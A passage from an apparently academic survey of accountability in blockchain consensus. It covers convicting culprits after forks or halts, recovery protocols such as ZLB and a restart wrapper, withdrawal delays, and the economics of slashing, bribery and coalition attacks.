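The evidence so far consists of messages that liars signed. If participants 4 to 7 stop voting instead, the group of ten halts, and their withheld votes look like lost messages. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) proves that no protocol with the highest possible fault thresholds can convict the culprits under partial synchrony.

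They therefore make a stronger assumption about the network. In any sufficiently long stretch of time, messages may exceed the known time limit in at most a fraction *x* of the periods. If *x* is 0, messages are always on time, and if *x* is 1, the assumption adds nothing to partial synchrony. They also count a transaction as blocked once it misses a deadline, because otherwise it might still go through later. Those who block it can then be convicted if *x* is below one half and fewer than half of the participants lie. With ten participants, this covers only four liars, since three cannot halt the group and five are already half of it.

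In the protocol, a modified Tendermint, participants continually publish the messages they have received. These records show whom each participant blames for a lack of progress. The protocol assigns blame for batches of rounds, each long enough that it very probably includes an honest leader. If messages arrive on time during a batch, no honest participant blames another. If such a batch has an honest leader but still makes no progress, all honest participants blame the same liars, who make up at least a third of the group.

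Because honest participants are a majority, a majority never blames an honest participant in a good batch. More than half of the batches are good, so anyone a majority blames in more than half of all batches was blamed in at least one good batch and must be guilty.

This test never convicts an honest participant, but it may fail to convict anyone, because liars can take turns being silent and the blame in bad batches may fall on honest participants. The protocol therefore first discards misleading batches. In each batch it keeps, a majority must blame at least a third of the group. The batch's list of blamed participants must also overlap with the lists of at least half the batches, each time by at least a sixth of the group.

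Every good batch without progress passes this filter. The blame lists from any two such batches each contain at least a third of the group, all liars. Since liars make up less than half of the group, the two lists must share at least a sixth of the group. A bad batch can pass only if its list shares at least a sixth of the group with a good batch's list, so its list contains at least that many liars. Good batches are still a majority, so the liars on the average remaining list make up at least a quarter of the group. Because liars are less than half of the group, the average liar receives majority blame in more than half of the remaining batches, so at least one liar fails the test.

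A refined version yields more convictions. With 100 participants and at most 40 liars, the formula gives about 32 convictions if 10% of the periods are bad and about 25 if 40% are.

This kind of evidence is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. It could convict an innocent participant if the network was worse than assumed or most participants lied, whereas a double vote proves guilt even then. This evidence is also slow to produce. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider their assumption plausible for the internet if the stretch of time is tens of hours, and a transaction has to stay blocked for that long before the delay counts as a violation.

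*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) proves that timestamping data on Bitcoin does not let a group convict those who block transactions unless the group uploads its blocks in full. *BlueBottle* (2025) instead relies on a separate set of guards to agree on who caused a fork or a halt, and the guards' messages must arrive within a known time.

Liars can also escape blame by ignoring only some of the others. In a group of ten with a fault threshold of three, a lone liar can safely ignore three honest participants, because those three could be liars falsely claiming to have heard nothing. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no protocol can do better, and presents one that exposes anyone who ignores a fourth. After each vote, participants publish signed lists of the votes they received, and a conviction requires accusations from more than half the group. Requiring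 a majority protects honest participants from being convicted because of lost messages. When 2% of messages were lost, requiring only one accusation more than the fault threshold would have convicted 91.2% of honest participants, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule.

### When participants come and go

A quorum of seven makes forks provable, but it halts the group of ten whenever four participants are offline. Bitcoin keeps running no matter how many miners leave. In *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets*, Neu, Tas and Tse (2021) proved that if a protocol keeps making progress as participants come and go, it cannot guarantee proof against even one culprit after a fork, even if every message arrives on time.

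Such a protocol cannot require a minimum number of votes, because it has to let whoever is online extend the record. Suppose five of ten participants are liars. They stop communicating with the honest five and build a private record. The honest five assume the others are offline and build a different one. When the liars reveal their record, each side can claim that it was online while the other was absent. Nobody has signed two conflicting statements, so an investigator cannot tell which five are lying.

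Neu and colleagues get around the dilemma by keeping two records, one of which is the beginning of the other. The full record grows like Bitcoin's, with participants extending the longest chain of blocks. From time to time, the group fixes part of it in place:

1. A randomly chosen leader proposes a block several places back from the end of its chain as a checkpoint.
2. Participants accept the proposal if the block is on their own chain and follows all earlier checkpoints. Otherwise they reject it.
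3. An accountable protocol such as HotStuff puts the votes in order, so that everyone counts the same ones.
4. If two thirds of all participants accept, the block becomes a checkpoint, and from then on honest participants extend only chains that contain it. If a third reject, the attempt ends and another leader tries.

The full record keeps growing as long as fewer than half of the participants online are liars, but it is safe only while the network is not split. The part up to the latest checkpoint stops growing when too few participants are online, but any fork in it yields proof of guilt against at least a third of the group. Users choose which record to rely on. In Neu and colleagues' example, a coffee shop might keep serving customers and accept a small risk that payments are reversed, while a car dealer would rather wait for the next checkpoint.

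Casper had already combined a chain of blocks with voting on checkpoints, but Neu and colleagues point out that it did not state precisely what the combination should guarantee. They tested their own design with 4,100 participants running on 50 rented machines around the world. Both records kept growing when a quarter of the participants were hostile, although checkpoints were sometimes slightly late. The test aimed to set a checkpoint about every five minutes, and purchases recorded since the last one still have no accountability.

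### Accomplices who vote once

Liars who back only one value can remain undetected, like the fifth liar in the one-round fork, even when the group is fixed and the protocol preserves all the evidence. With six liars, two can do this, which still leaves proof against only the four who voted for both values.

If the group removes those four, six participants remain, and two of them are liars. A group of six can tolerate only one.

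## Excluding the guilty and merging forks, 2020 to 2026

With five liars instead of six, removing the convicted ones is enough. Suppose, as in the earlier five-liar fork, that participants 3 to 7 lie but participant 3 votes only for A, so the certificates prove only participants 4 to 7 guilty. Removing those four leaves six members, including one liar, and a group of six can tolerate at most one.

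In a large group, this works as long as liars make up less than five ninths of the members. A fork provides proof against at least a third of the group, and excluding them leaves at most two thirds. Liars must make up less than a third of those who remain, or less than two ninths of the original group. The limit is therefore one third plus two ninths, which is five ninths.

The honest participants still have to agree on whom to remove, even though they may hold different evidence. Suppose participant 3 did sign a vote for B after all, but sent it only to participant 9. Participant 9 can then convict five liars, while the other honest participants can convict only four. If everyone ignored the participants they could convict, the others would count votes in a group of six and participant 9 in a group of five. Votes from participants 1, 2, 3 and 8 would be two thirds of the larger group, but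 participant 9 would count only three valid votes out of five. As Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) point out in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, an accountable protocol guarantees that proofs of guilt exist, but it does not guarantee that honest participants agree on a set of culprits. They must also agree on which record to continue from.

Some designs leave both choices to an administrator, who removes the culprits and restarts the system. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that during an attack there may be no administrator whom everyone accepts, and that a lot of money can depend on whose transactions the administrator undoes.

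### Voting the culprits out

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2020), in *ZLB*, had the participants settle the matter themselves. They call ZLB, short for Zero-Loss Blockchain, the first blockchain to tolerate an attacker who controls more than half of the participants. It recovers from a fork in five steps:

1. Participants use Polygraph to decide on a set of transactions. They compare certificates in the background while they work on the next set.
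2. A participant that holds proofs of guilt against a third of the group, or four of ten, stops any unfinished decision and ignores the culprits from then on.
3. The others vote, again with Polygraph, on which proofs to accept. They exclude everyone whom those proofs convict.
4. They vote on replacements from a pool of candidates, which brings the group back to its original size.
5. They merge the branches into one record.

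The exclusion vote has to work while participants still disagree about who may vote, so they shorten their lists of voters during the vote. A participant that receives a new proof forwards it to everyone, removes the culprit from its list, and rechecks the certificates it already holds against two thirds of the shorter list. In the example, participant 9 starts with five voters on its list and the others start with six. When participant 9's proof against participant 3 reaches the others, they remove participant 3 and everyone has the same five. This works without a limit on message delays because the number of culprits is finite and every proof eventually arrives. The exclusion vote cannot fork in the meantime if liars made up less than five ninths of the group at the start. Everyone taking part has already removed at least a third of the group, which leaves liars as less than a third of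 any remaining list.

To choose replacements, each participant proposes as many candidates as the group has lost, and a fixed rule draws evenly from the proposals that the vote accepts. Even if all four newcomers are liars, the group has no more liars than before. But it may fork again and have to exclude another third.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that the forks eventually stop if the pool is finite and contains enough honest candidates. They also assume that nobody enters the group from the pool twice, so the proof does not cover culprits who return under new names. Finally, they assume that the attacker does not switch to other participants until the group has replaced the ones it controls.

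### Paying both sellers

Suppose Alice has $1 million and helps the liars cause a fork. She pays the whole sum to Bob on branch A and to Carol on branch B. Most blockchains would discard one branch, and either Bob or Carol would lose the money. ZLB keeps both payments. When participants merge a block from the other branch, they skip the transactions they already have and carry out those whose money is still available. Carol's payment spends money already paid to Bob, so they take $1 million from the culprits' deposits to cover it. If the missing money becomes available later in the merge, they return it to the deposits.

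How much each participant must deposit depends on how long a fork is likely to last. Let *G* be the most that a single block can pay out, *a* the number of branches, and *bG* the combined deposit of the smallest group that can cause a fork. Deposits stay locked for *m* blocks. If an attack has probability *ρ* of surviving each block, it outlasts the deposits with probability *ρ*ᵐ⁺¹. On average, the culprits forfeit at least as much as they steal if

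*b*(1 − *ρ*ᵐ⁺¹) ≥ (*a* − 1)*ρ*ᵐ⁺¹

For instance, suppose the group of ten limits each block to 100 coins and each participant deposits 2.5. The four participants needed for a fork have 10 coins at stake, so *b* is 0.1. A fork with two branches can bring in 100 coins. If the fork has a 50% chance of surviving each block, the group needs to lock deposits for three blocks. The attack then succeeds once in 16 attempts, so the attackers gain an average of 6.25 coins per attempt and lose an average of about 9.4 in deposits. With a 90% chance of survival, the lock has to last 22 blocks.

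A small deposit can thus protect a much larger sum, but only on average. When a fork outlasts the deposits, the victims can be repaid only from what earlier failed attacks have left in the pot. The calculation also fails if attackers can keep the honest participants apart for as long as they like, because *ρ* is then 1 and no deposit satisfies the condition. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli acknowledge this and assume for the calculation that attackers cannot communicate infinitely faster than the honest participants they have separated. ZLB can therefore exclude culprits without any known limit on delays, but it cannot guarantee that nobody loses money.

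### Liars who keep taking part

No group can make decisions if most of its members go silent, so ZLB can survive a faulty majority only if most of the faulty participants stay active. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli call a participant *deceitful* if it sends contradictory messages to cause a fork, and *benign* if it crashes or sends useless messages. They expect deceit to be the more common fault on blockchains, where participants can steal money through a successful fork but earn nothing by staying idle.

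The 2020 design recovers if deceitful participants make up less than five ninths of the group and benign ones make up less than a third of those who remain after the group excludes all the deceitful ones. For example, a group of ten can include five deceitful participants and one benign one. Once the five deceitful participants are excluded, the other five can reach decisions even if the benign one stays silent.

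This version also assumes that deceitful participants eventually behave honestly if their attacks keep failing. Otherwise, they could hold up decisions forever with contradictory messages. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023) removed that assumption in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* by designing Basilic, a family of consensus protocols. In these protocols, participants exclude anyone they catch sending contradictory messages during the vote, then lower the number of votes required.

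The 2023 version also adds a third class, *Byzantine* participants, who can commit both kinds of fault. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli proved that under partial synchrony, a group can be sure of agreement only if its size exceeds the sum of three times the number of Byzantine participants, the number of deceitful ones and twice the number of benign ones. Basilic reaches this limit. How many participants of each class a group of ten can tolerate depends on how many votes it initially requires for a decision.

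| Votes required | Most participants who may be deceitful | Most who may be benign |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |

A Byzantine participant counts towards both limits. With seven votes required, the group can tolerate three deceitful and three benign participants at once, but only three Byzantine ones. These limits apply to preventing forks, whereas the five-ninths limit applies to recovering from them. A low vote requirement would suit a data centre, where crashes are more common than deceit, and a high one would suit an open payment network.

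Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli tested the 2020 version on up to 100 rented machines. With 90 machines on two continents and no faults, it handled 16,626 transactions a second, 5.6 times as many as HotStuff. Much of that lead comes from combining many participants' proposals in each decision, whereas HotStuff accepts only one.

In the attack tests, just under five ninths of the participants were deceitful, and messages between groups of honest participants were delayed. With delays like those on real networks, the attackers barely managed a single conflicting decision. With 100 participants and an average delay of ten seconds between groups, they caused up to 52 conflicting decisions. Attacking the earlier step, in which participants broadcast their proposals, caused up to 165 with an average delay of five seconds.

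Merging the records was much faster than voting. Two blocks of 10,000 transactions merged in 41 milliseconds, even when every transaction conflicted. The exclusion vote took 57 seconds, largely because everyone had to check the proofs, and the vote on replacements took 21 seconds. Both votes were faster when messages travelled faster.

### Restarting with a smaller group

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden note that ZLB puts no limit on how old a disputed decision can be. If a network failure splits the group for a month, the two sides may have a month of conflicting transactions to merge. To limit this, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed a "wrapper" that a group can add to any accountable protocol. After each fork, the participants remove the culprits without replacing them, agree on a starting record and run the same protocol again.

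The wrapper uses two time limits. Once the network has settled, messages arrive within Δ, perhaps a few seconds, and ordinary decisions take time proportional to Δ. The second limit, Δ*, is much longer and should cover even the delays around an attack, including the time participants may need to reach each other through other channels. If messages take longer than Δ*, a group of ten still has the usual guarantees with up to three liars, but recovery may fail.

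A decision becomes *strongly final* for a participant once 2Δ* has passed since they accepted it, without any sign of a fork. Suppose Δ* is one day and participant 1 accepts A at noon on Monday. The certificate for A reaches every honest participant by noon on Tuesday. Anyone who has accepted B by then can see the fork, and evidence of it reaches participant 1 by noon on Wednesday. If participant 1 has heard nothing by then, all honest participants have accepted A.

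When a fork does come to light, recovery proceeds as follows:

1. Each honest participant stops the protocol and sends everyone a signed report of its record.
2. After waiting for the reports, a leader proposes which convicted participants to remove and which record to restart from. This must be the longest record that more than half of the remaining participants' reports support.
3. The remaining participants check the evidence and the reports, then vote. If more than half approve, they wait another 2Δ* to see whether the leader has sent a different proposal to anyone else.
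4. If they find no second proposal, they vote again to confirm. Once more than half have done so, the smaller group restarts the protocol, and participants resubmit any transactions that are missing from the new record.

In the example, the six remaining participants share the same record up to the fork. Participants 1 and 2 report that A came next, and participants 8, 9 and 10 report B. Participant 3, the one remaining liar, can determine whether B survives. If it reports B, more than half of the six reports support B, so B survives and A is undone. If it reports neither, B has only half, and the group restarts from the point before the fork with neither A nor B final. Participant 3 cannot save A, which would have only three reports even with its support. It also cannot undo a strongly final decision, because all five honest participants report that decision.

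A simple majority is enough for these votes because messages arrive within Δ* and most of the remaining participants are honest. If liars make up less than two thirds of the group and a fork provides proof against at least a third of it, fewer than half of the remaining participants are liars.

Removing culprits also limits how often the record can fork. Among ten participants, up to three liars cannot cause a fork, four or five can cause at most one, and six can cause two. With six liars, the first recovery leaves two liars among six participants, just enough to fork a group that requires two thirds of the votes. The second recovery leaves only the four honest participants. In a large group, the limits corresponding to three, five and six liars are one third, five ninths and two thirds of the participants.

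Recovery can be slow. It starts with a wait of 2Δ*, and each leader's turn then lasts 8Δ*. With a Δ* of one day, the group may be out of action for about ten days if the first leader is honest, and each dishonest leader before the first honest one can add eight more. The order of leaders is random, so a long run of dishonest ones is unlikely. A larger Δ* is more cautious but lengthens the stoppage, so a group would have to weigh one against the other. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden support their design with proofs but no measurements.

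### Why some history must go

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also proved that every design needs a limit like Δ*. Liars who make up more than a third of the group can lead the two sides of a split network to conflicting decisions, as in the argument that sets the fault threshold under partial synchrony. Each side keeps its decision while the split lasts, and one side must eventually undo its own. The group may therefore have to undo decisions almost as old as the longest possible delay. Under partial synchrony there is no longest delay, so there is no limit on how old those decisions can be. The wrapper undoes only decisions from the last 2Δ*, which is within a factor of two of the best possible. Whether any protocol can close that gap is an open question.

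Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that if more than two thirds of participants lie, no protocol can limit both the age of the decisions it undoes and the number of forks, even if every message arrives on time. Suppose seven of ten participants lie. The three honest participants accepted A weeks ago. Three of the liars pretend to be an honest group that accepted B weeks ago, and the other four deal with both groups. The signatures prove that those four lied, which leaves two groups of three with equally good claims. A rule that protects old decisions would have to protect both A and B. The proof extends this argument to groups of any size.

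Below two thirds, the wrapper's limits are the best possible in another sense. No protocol that keeps making decisions despite as many liars can guarantee a lower maximum number of forks, and any protocol that tolerates more liars without stalling must allow more forks.

A group that cannot rely on any Δ* can still recover if it accepts that old decisions may change. Gong and colleagues' *Recovery from Excessive Faults in Partially Synchronous BFT SMR* (2025), which Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite, has the same limits of five ninths after one recovery and two thirds after two. It assumes that liars, much like ZLB's deceitful participants, try only to cause forks and never to halt the group.

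### Guards outside the core

The wrapper leaves repair to the group that has just forked, while *BlueBottle* brings in a larger group. A core of roughly 100 participants runs a fast protocol, and everyone with a deposit, several hundred in all, acts as a guard. Core members are guards too, so an attacker cannot block recovery just by corrupting a few outsiders.

The core's ordinary decisions take two message delays but are safe only if fewer than a fifth of its members lie. Users who want more protection can wait two more message delays for a checkpoint. Honest core members propose only one checkpoint at each height, so conflicting checkpoints are impossible unless at least 60% of the core double-votes.

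After a fork, a participant with the evidence broadcasts a list of culprits that it cannot change later. In a core of 101, the list must name at least 21. The other participants sign the list if they agree that everyone on it misbehaved, and the first valid list the broadcast delivers determines whom the group excludes. The participants then choose a branch to continue. Recovery keeps the checkpoints but can discard decisions that only the fast protocol made.

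This works if messages between guards arrive within a known time and liars hold less than half of all deposits. Core members must also hold about five sixths of the deposits. Otherwise, an attacker with just under half of all deposits could concentrate them in the core and hold 60% of the deposits there.

The guards outside the core hold only about a sixth of the deposits, but their votes can be decisive. If liars hold 59% of the core's deposits, they have about 49% of the total. Honest core members have 34%, which is not enough to exclude anyone by majority. The outside guards' 17% raises the honest share to 51% if all of them are honest and take part.

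### What a merge cannot undo

ZLB can pay both Bob and Carol because coins are interchangeable. If Alice had sold the same house to both, the culprits' deposits could compensate one buyer but not provide a second house. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli therefore limit their deposit calculation to interchangeable assets.

Participants may also have acted on a decision outside the record. For example, a seller may already have shipped the goods, which Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli give as a reason for not simply undoing transactions. Under ZLB, the seller still gets paid if the deposits are large enough, but under the wrapper, the group may cancel a recent payment, leaving the seller to try to recover the goods some other way.

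Compensation doesn't help if the damage can't be priced or exceeds what the culprits can pay. Suppose one branch contains an instruction to open a dam's floodgates and the other an instruction to keep them shut. If an engineer opens the gates, the group can later agree on which instruction was valid, but it can't recover the water already released.

Anyone about to do something irreversible can wait until a fork is impossible, or at least until the group can no longer undo the decision. In ZLB, a participant can wait for matching confirmations from more of the group than a decision requires. If five of ten participants may be lying, ruling out a fork takes nine matching confirmations. The wait may never end, because two liars can keep the count below nine by staying silent.

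The wrapper offers a definite date instead, since a strongly final decision is safe if the assumptions about delays and liars hold. A participant who trusts that messages will arrive within an hour can act after two hours, even if the group has set Δ* at a day, but it bears the risk of being wrong. Waiting delays every irreversible action, including the great majority that no fork would have affected. Sellers who rely on compensation can ship at once, but they need the culprits' deposits to still be available when the fork is discovered.

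## Whether the penalty can be collected, 2018 to 2026

The Casper theorem guarantees proof of guilt, but not that the penalty will be collected. Culprits keep their deposits if they withdraw them before anyone notices the fork, or if nobody carries out the penalty. A large enough coalition can also keep the penalty out of the record altogether. Researchers disagree about how much the threat of a penalty still deters misbehavior.

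### Culprits who have already left

An attacker can mount a long-range attack by buying old signing keys from former participants. The keys are cheap because they are worthless to participants who have withdrawn their deposits and sold the coins. With seven of the ten keys from a payment network's first year, the attacker can sign a different version of that year in which the original members hand over to new members the attacker controls. The attacker can then build a complete rival record from there.

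The seven old members have no deposits left to lose, and a newcomer who sees both records has no grounds for accusing the current members on either side. In *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, Tas, Tse and colleagues formalize this argument. They call a protocol slashably safe if, after any fork, everyone who looks at the record can convict a guaranteed number of culprits whose deposits are still locked. They prove that no proof-of-stake protocol can be slashably safe and also keep making decisions unless its users trust some source of information outside it.

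Two defences against long-range attacks do not change this. Key-evolving signatures rely on participants to keep replacing their keys and delete the old ones so that they have nothing to sell later, but participants who plan an attack can keep their old keys, and even honest ones may keep a key that could be worth money one day. Verifiable delay functions are calculations that take a known minimum time, so a record containing them cannot have been made up recently. A coalition with enough votes can get around this by secretly building a rival record from the start, running the calculations for both records, and publishing the rival one after its members have withdrawn.

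Draining the deposits of absent members, as Casper does, gives attackers another method. *Babylon* (2022) describes a coalition that builds a private record on which the honest participants appear to be absent and gradually lose their deposits. On the public record, the coalition is absent and loses its own deposits, and someone who joins later cannot tell which group was really absent.

In practice, users get a recent checkpoint from people they trust. Agreement on these checkpoints spreads slowly, so networks keep deposits locked long after a participant asks to leave. In 2022, Tas and colleagues put the delay at about 13 days for Ethereum, 14 for Avalanche and 21 for networks in the Cosmos family.

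### Bitcoin as a clock

Tas and colleagues propose replacing this informal trust with Bitcoin, which can show which of two records existed first. In their design, also called Babylon, the membership stays fixed for a set number of blocks. The participants then sign a hash of the latest block and post the hash and signatures on Bitcoin as a checkpoint. If two records conflict, the one with the earlier checkpoint takes precedence. If someone invents a false record of the first year in the third year, it will have no checkpoint from the first year, and inserting one would mean redoing all of Bitcoin's mining since then.

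The record can still fork after the latest checkpoint, but the culprits' deposits remain locked because nobody can withdraw until Bitcoin has confirmed the time of the request. In tests, this method shortened the withdrawal delay from weeks to less than five hours, and posting the checkpoints cost less than $10,000 a year.

A coalition with two thirds of the votes can also post checkpoints for blocks it keeps hidden, continue with a different public record, withdraw its deposits, and then reveal the hidden blocks. Newcomers would accept the hidden blocks because their checkpoints are older. Babylon's users stop accepting new blocks as soon as they see a properly signed checkpoint whose block they cannot obtain. This prevents the fork but lets the coalition halt the network.

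*Pikachu* (2022) also anchors a proof-of-stake record in Bitcoin. According to Tas and colleagues, it keeps the record safe while fewer than a third of the current members lie, but does not guarantee that culprits can lose their deposits after a fork. Babylon does guarantee this, but Bitcoin only establishes the order of events, and the network's own participants still have to take the deposits. Tas and colleagues call the culprits "slashable" because a network that has stopped may never process the penalty.

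Users who don't want to rely on penalties can wait until a payment's block has a checkpoint on Bitcoin. The payment is then safe no matter how many participants lie, provided Bitcoin is secure, but confirming it takes as long as confirming a Bitcoin payment.

### A penalty that spares the honest

The traditional argument for Bitcoin's security, made by its inventor, Nakamoto, is that someone with most of the mining power would rather earn new coins than destroy the value of their own wealth by attacking. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, reply that there is little evidence that double spending crashes a currency's price. Bitcoin's users could also respond to an attack by changing the mining puzzle, which would make the attacker's specialised machines useless. But a price crash or a new puzzle would hurt honest people as much as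 the attacker.

Budish and colleagues therefore ask when a protocol can make attackers alone pay. They compare what participants have invested with what they can still get out, valuing both at fixed prices so that a crash cannot count as punishment. A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if it meets two conditions:

1. Honest participants can always recover everything they have invested.
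2. After any fork, there comes a time when the attackers cannot.

The second condition matters because holding enough coins for an attack is cheap if the attacker gets them back. Suppose an attacker needs 40 coins for one day and could otherwise earn 5% a year on them. The attacker would lose about 0.005 coins in interest, but confiscation would take all 40. Budish made the same point earlier about mining power, which an attacker also needs only briefly.

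If a protocol has to keep running with an unknown number of participants offline, it cannot be EAAC when attackers hold at least half of the resources. As in Neu and colleagues' dilemma, two equal groups can each claim that the other was absent. A rule that takes the attackers' deposits would take the honest participants' deposits if the two groups swapped roles. This rules out targeted penalties for Bitcoin and for proof-of-stake systems that only follow the longest chain.

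A second impossibility applies under partial synchrony, even if every honest participant stays online. Suppose participants 4 to 7 again vote with both sides of a split network. They then ask both sides to return their deposits, and both sides do so because neither has seen a fork. When the network recovers, the honest participants can convict all four, but the deposits are gone. A collapse in the coin's price would not hurt the culprits either, because they have already sold their coins.

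This attack works whenever messages can be delayed for longer than it takes to confirm a few transactions and cash out. The waiting time for withdrawals therefore has to grow with the longest possible network delay, even if payments normally take seconds. Budish and colleagues think this justifies Ethereum's long waiting time.

They also designed a protocol that does collect the penalty. It uses two time limits, Δ for normal operation and the much longer Δ* for an attack. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden later used the same two limits in their wrapper. The protocol is EAAC if attackers hold less than two thirds of the deposits.

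The protocol adds a third voting step to Tendermint because the usual two can leave honest participants without the evidence for too long. With the third step, every honest participant has the evidence within 2Δ* of the first one entering the next membership period. The deposits behind the fork stay locked until that period ends, so if Δ* is one week, periods longer than two weeks leave enough time. The honest participants then agree on a new starting record in which the culprits' deposits are unspendable.

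Attackers who control a share ρ > 1/3 of all deposits can hold some of theirs back from the fork and keep a fraction (ρ − 1/3)/ρ of them. Attackers with half of all deposits can keep a third of their own, and those with 60% can keep about 44%. No protocol with the usual fault threshold can guarantee a larger loss. "Expensive" means only that the attackers lose something. The definition leaves out what they gain from spending money twice, so an EAAC protocol can still be profitable to attack.

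### The price of a bribe

Slashing may still deter people from joining an attack, as Kannan and Deb (2023) argue in *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, an article on the website of the technology investor a16z crypto. They work on EigenLayer, a service that depends on slashing and that the article uses as an example.

Suppose each of the ten participants has a deposit of 10 coins and expects a reward of 1 for honest work. An outsider who wants a fork offers a bribe of 1.1 if the attack fails and 0.1 if it succeeds. Kannan and Deb assume that, without slashing, a successful attack makes the coin worthless, which is the assumption most favorable to relying on the market to punish attackers. They assume that, with slashing, the coin keeps its value. A participant then ends up with the following amounts.

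| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing, refuses the bribe | 11 | 0 |
| No slashing, accepts the bribe | 11.1 | 0.1 |
| Slashing, refuses the bribe | 11 | 10 |
| Slashing, accepts the bribe | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Without slashing, each participant does better by accepting the bribe, whatever the others do. A price crash hits everyone equally, so no one can avoid it by refusing. If four participants accept and the attack succeeds, the briber pays 0.4 coins, and could have offered even less. With slashing, each of the four would want at least 10 coins for a successful attack, so the attack would cost the briber at least 40. In general, Kannan and Deb put the minimum cost at a third of all deposits.

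That minimum depends on the coin keeping its value. If the price collapsed despite slashing, a participant who refused would again have nothing after a successful attack, and a bribe of 0.1 would look attractive. The briber would have to promise more than 11 coins to each participant in case the attack failed, but would never have to pay if enough of them believed the promise. The calculation also assumes that the evidence reaches a record that everyone accepts and that the culprits' deposits are taken there.

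### A reward for betrayal

If participants attack for money, the group can also pay them to betray each other. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) distinguishes rational participants, who cause a fork only if they profit from it, from Byzantine ones, who may do anything. It rewards a rational participant for pretending to join a coalition and then exposing it.

The group first runs Polygraph but treats the result as provisional. If a coalition causes two conflicting provisional results, Polygraph produces proofs of guilt. A traitor in the coalition refuses to help finalise either result until it has those proofs, then submits them in a second stage. Participants commit to sealed evidence before revealing it, so accomplices cannot copy a traitor's claim. The group rewards one traitor chosen at random, punishes the rest of the coalition, and settles the disagreement before anybody can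 spend money twice.

The reward has to exceed what a rational participant would gain from the fork. If four participants could steal 60 coins and split them equally, each would get 15. The other three culprits' deposits total 30 coins, which is enough to pay a traitor more than 15 without charging honest participants. Each member then does better by betraying the coalition, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

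With *n* participants, of whom *k* are rational and *t* are Byzantine, TRAP works if *n* is greater than both 3*k*/2 + 3*t* and 2(*k* + *t*). A group of ten can therefore tolerate four colluders, one more than usual, if at least two of them are rational. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that this extra tolerance requires some reward for betrayal. But the second condition means that colluders must make up less than half of the group, so they never have enough votes to finalise decisions by themselves.

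### Counting accomplices first

*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows that participants can find out how many others are willing to join an attack before anyone signs anything punishable. The usual case for slashing assumes that looking for accomplices is dangerous, because a participant who signs two conflicting blocks to see who follows has already produced the evidence against itself.

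Their attack requires a coalition that reaches what they call the monopoly threshold, the smallest share of voting power with which any coalition can finalise two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the record on both branches. The threshold depends on the protocol and the network. In the group of ten, seven participants are certainly enough, since they can complete any quorum certificate without help. Four can cause a fork only if honest participants supply the missing votes on each side.

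The would-be attackers coordinate through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that applies its terms automatically:

1. Before a public deadline, each willing participant registers a signed statement of intent. This is not a vote for any block, so under the usual rule it is not evidence of double voting.
2. After the deadline, the contract adds up the voting power of those who registered. If it falls short of the monopoly threshold, the contract announces that the attack is off, and everyone continues to follow the protocol.
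3. If the total reaches the threshold, the members sign and finalise two conflicting blocks.
4. They leave every transaction that would punish a member out of both branches, include their own withdrawal requests, and keep both branches running until they have their deposits back.

By the time there is something to punish, the people who would be punished decide what goes into the record. Suppose each deposit is 10 coins and a successful attack earns each member ε, which can be any positive amount. If all the other willing participants follow the plan, one participant's choices lead to these results.

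| | Too few are willing | Enough are willing |
|---|---|---|
| Register and follow the plan | 0 | ε |
| Stay honest | 0 | 0 |
| Double-vote without registering | −10 | −10 |

The plan is an equilibrium: no willing participant can do better by departing from it alone. If too few are willing, a single participant cannot make the attack happen, so the best payoff available is 0. If enough are willing, everyone who follows the plan receives ε, the highest payoff in the game. Participants don't need to know how many others are willing, because the plan is the best choice in both cases. The deposit doesn't affect the result, because nobody who follows the plan loses it. Raising deposits from 10 coins to 1,000 would not deter an attack worth a hundredth of a coin to each willing participant.

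Chung and Liu-Zhang conclude that a network's security is not proportional to the deposits behind it. They note that Ethereum's documentation measures the cost of an attack by the value of all deposits, which were worth roughly $100 billion in September 2026. They do not prove that participants will attack. If everyone else stays honest, registering also earns nothing, so universal honesty is another equilibrium unless one participant can reach the threshold alone.

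### Informers and infiltrators

Paying informers might help, because if one member of a coalition of exactly seven informs, the remaining six may no longer be able to keep the penalty out of the record. Chung and Liu-Zhang counter this with a contract that requires each coalition member to hand over collateral when registering. The contract burns all the collateral if any member loses a deposit, and returns it only after every member has withdrawn safely.

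Suppose an informer receives 1 coin for each culprit. In the group of ten, a traitor could earn at most 9 coins by reporting the others, so collateral of 9 coins from each member cancels the benefit. If informers received the culprits' whole deposits, each member would have to put up 90 coins of collateral, nine times its own deposit. Large rewards therefore don't break the equilibrium, but they limit the attack to participants who can raise the collateral.

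The group might instead punish anyone who registers. Chung and Liu-Zhang's third version lets participants register through new accounts that nobody can connect to them. A rule that punished a participant for owning such an account could also punish an honest participant, because the public evidence would look the same. This version counts accounts and assumes that every participant has equal voting power.

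Counting accounts exposes the conspiracy to a Sybil attack. If the coalition is one member short, a participant could register twice to trigger the coalition's attack and collect 2ε. The contract prevents this by taking collateral of at least 2ε per account and returning it only once per participant, so anyone who registers twice loses at least as much as the two accounts earn.

These defences work against traitors who want money. In the model, honest participants never register, so nobody joins a coalition to sabotage it. In practice, an honest participant could register as the seventh member, wait until the other six had signed conflicting blocks, and then withhold its votes. It would lose its own collateral, but the six might lose their deposits too. Potential attackers would have to consider that possibility, which the model's payoffs do not include.

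### Enforcement from outside

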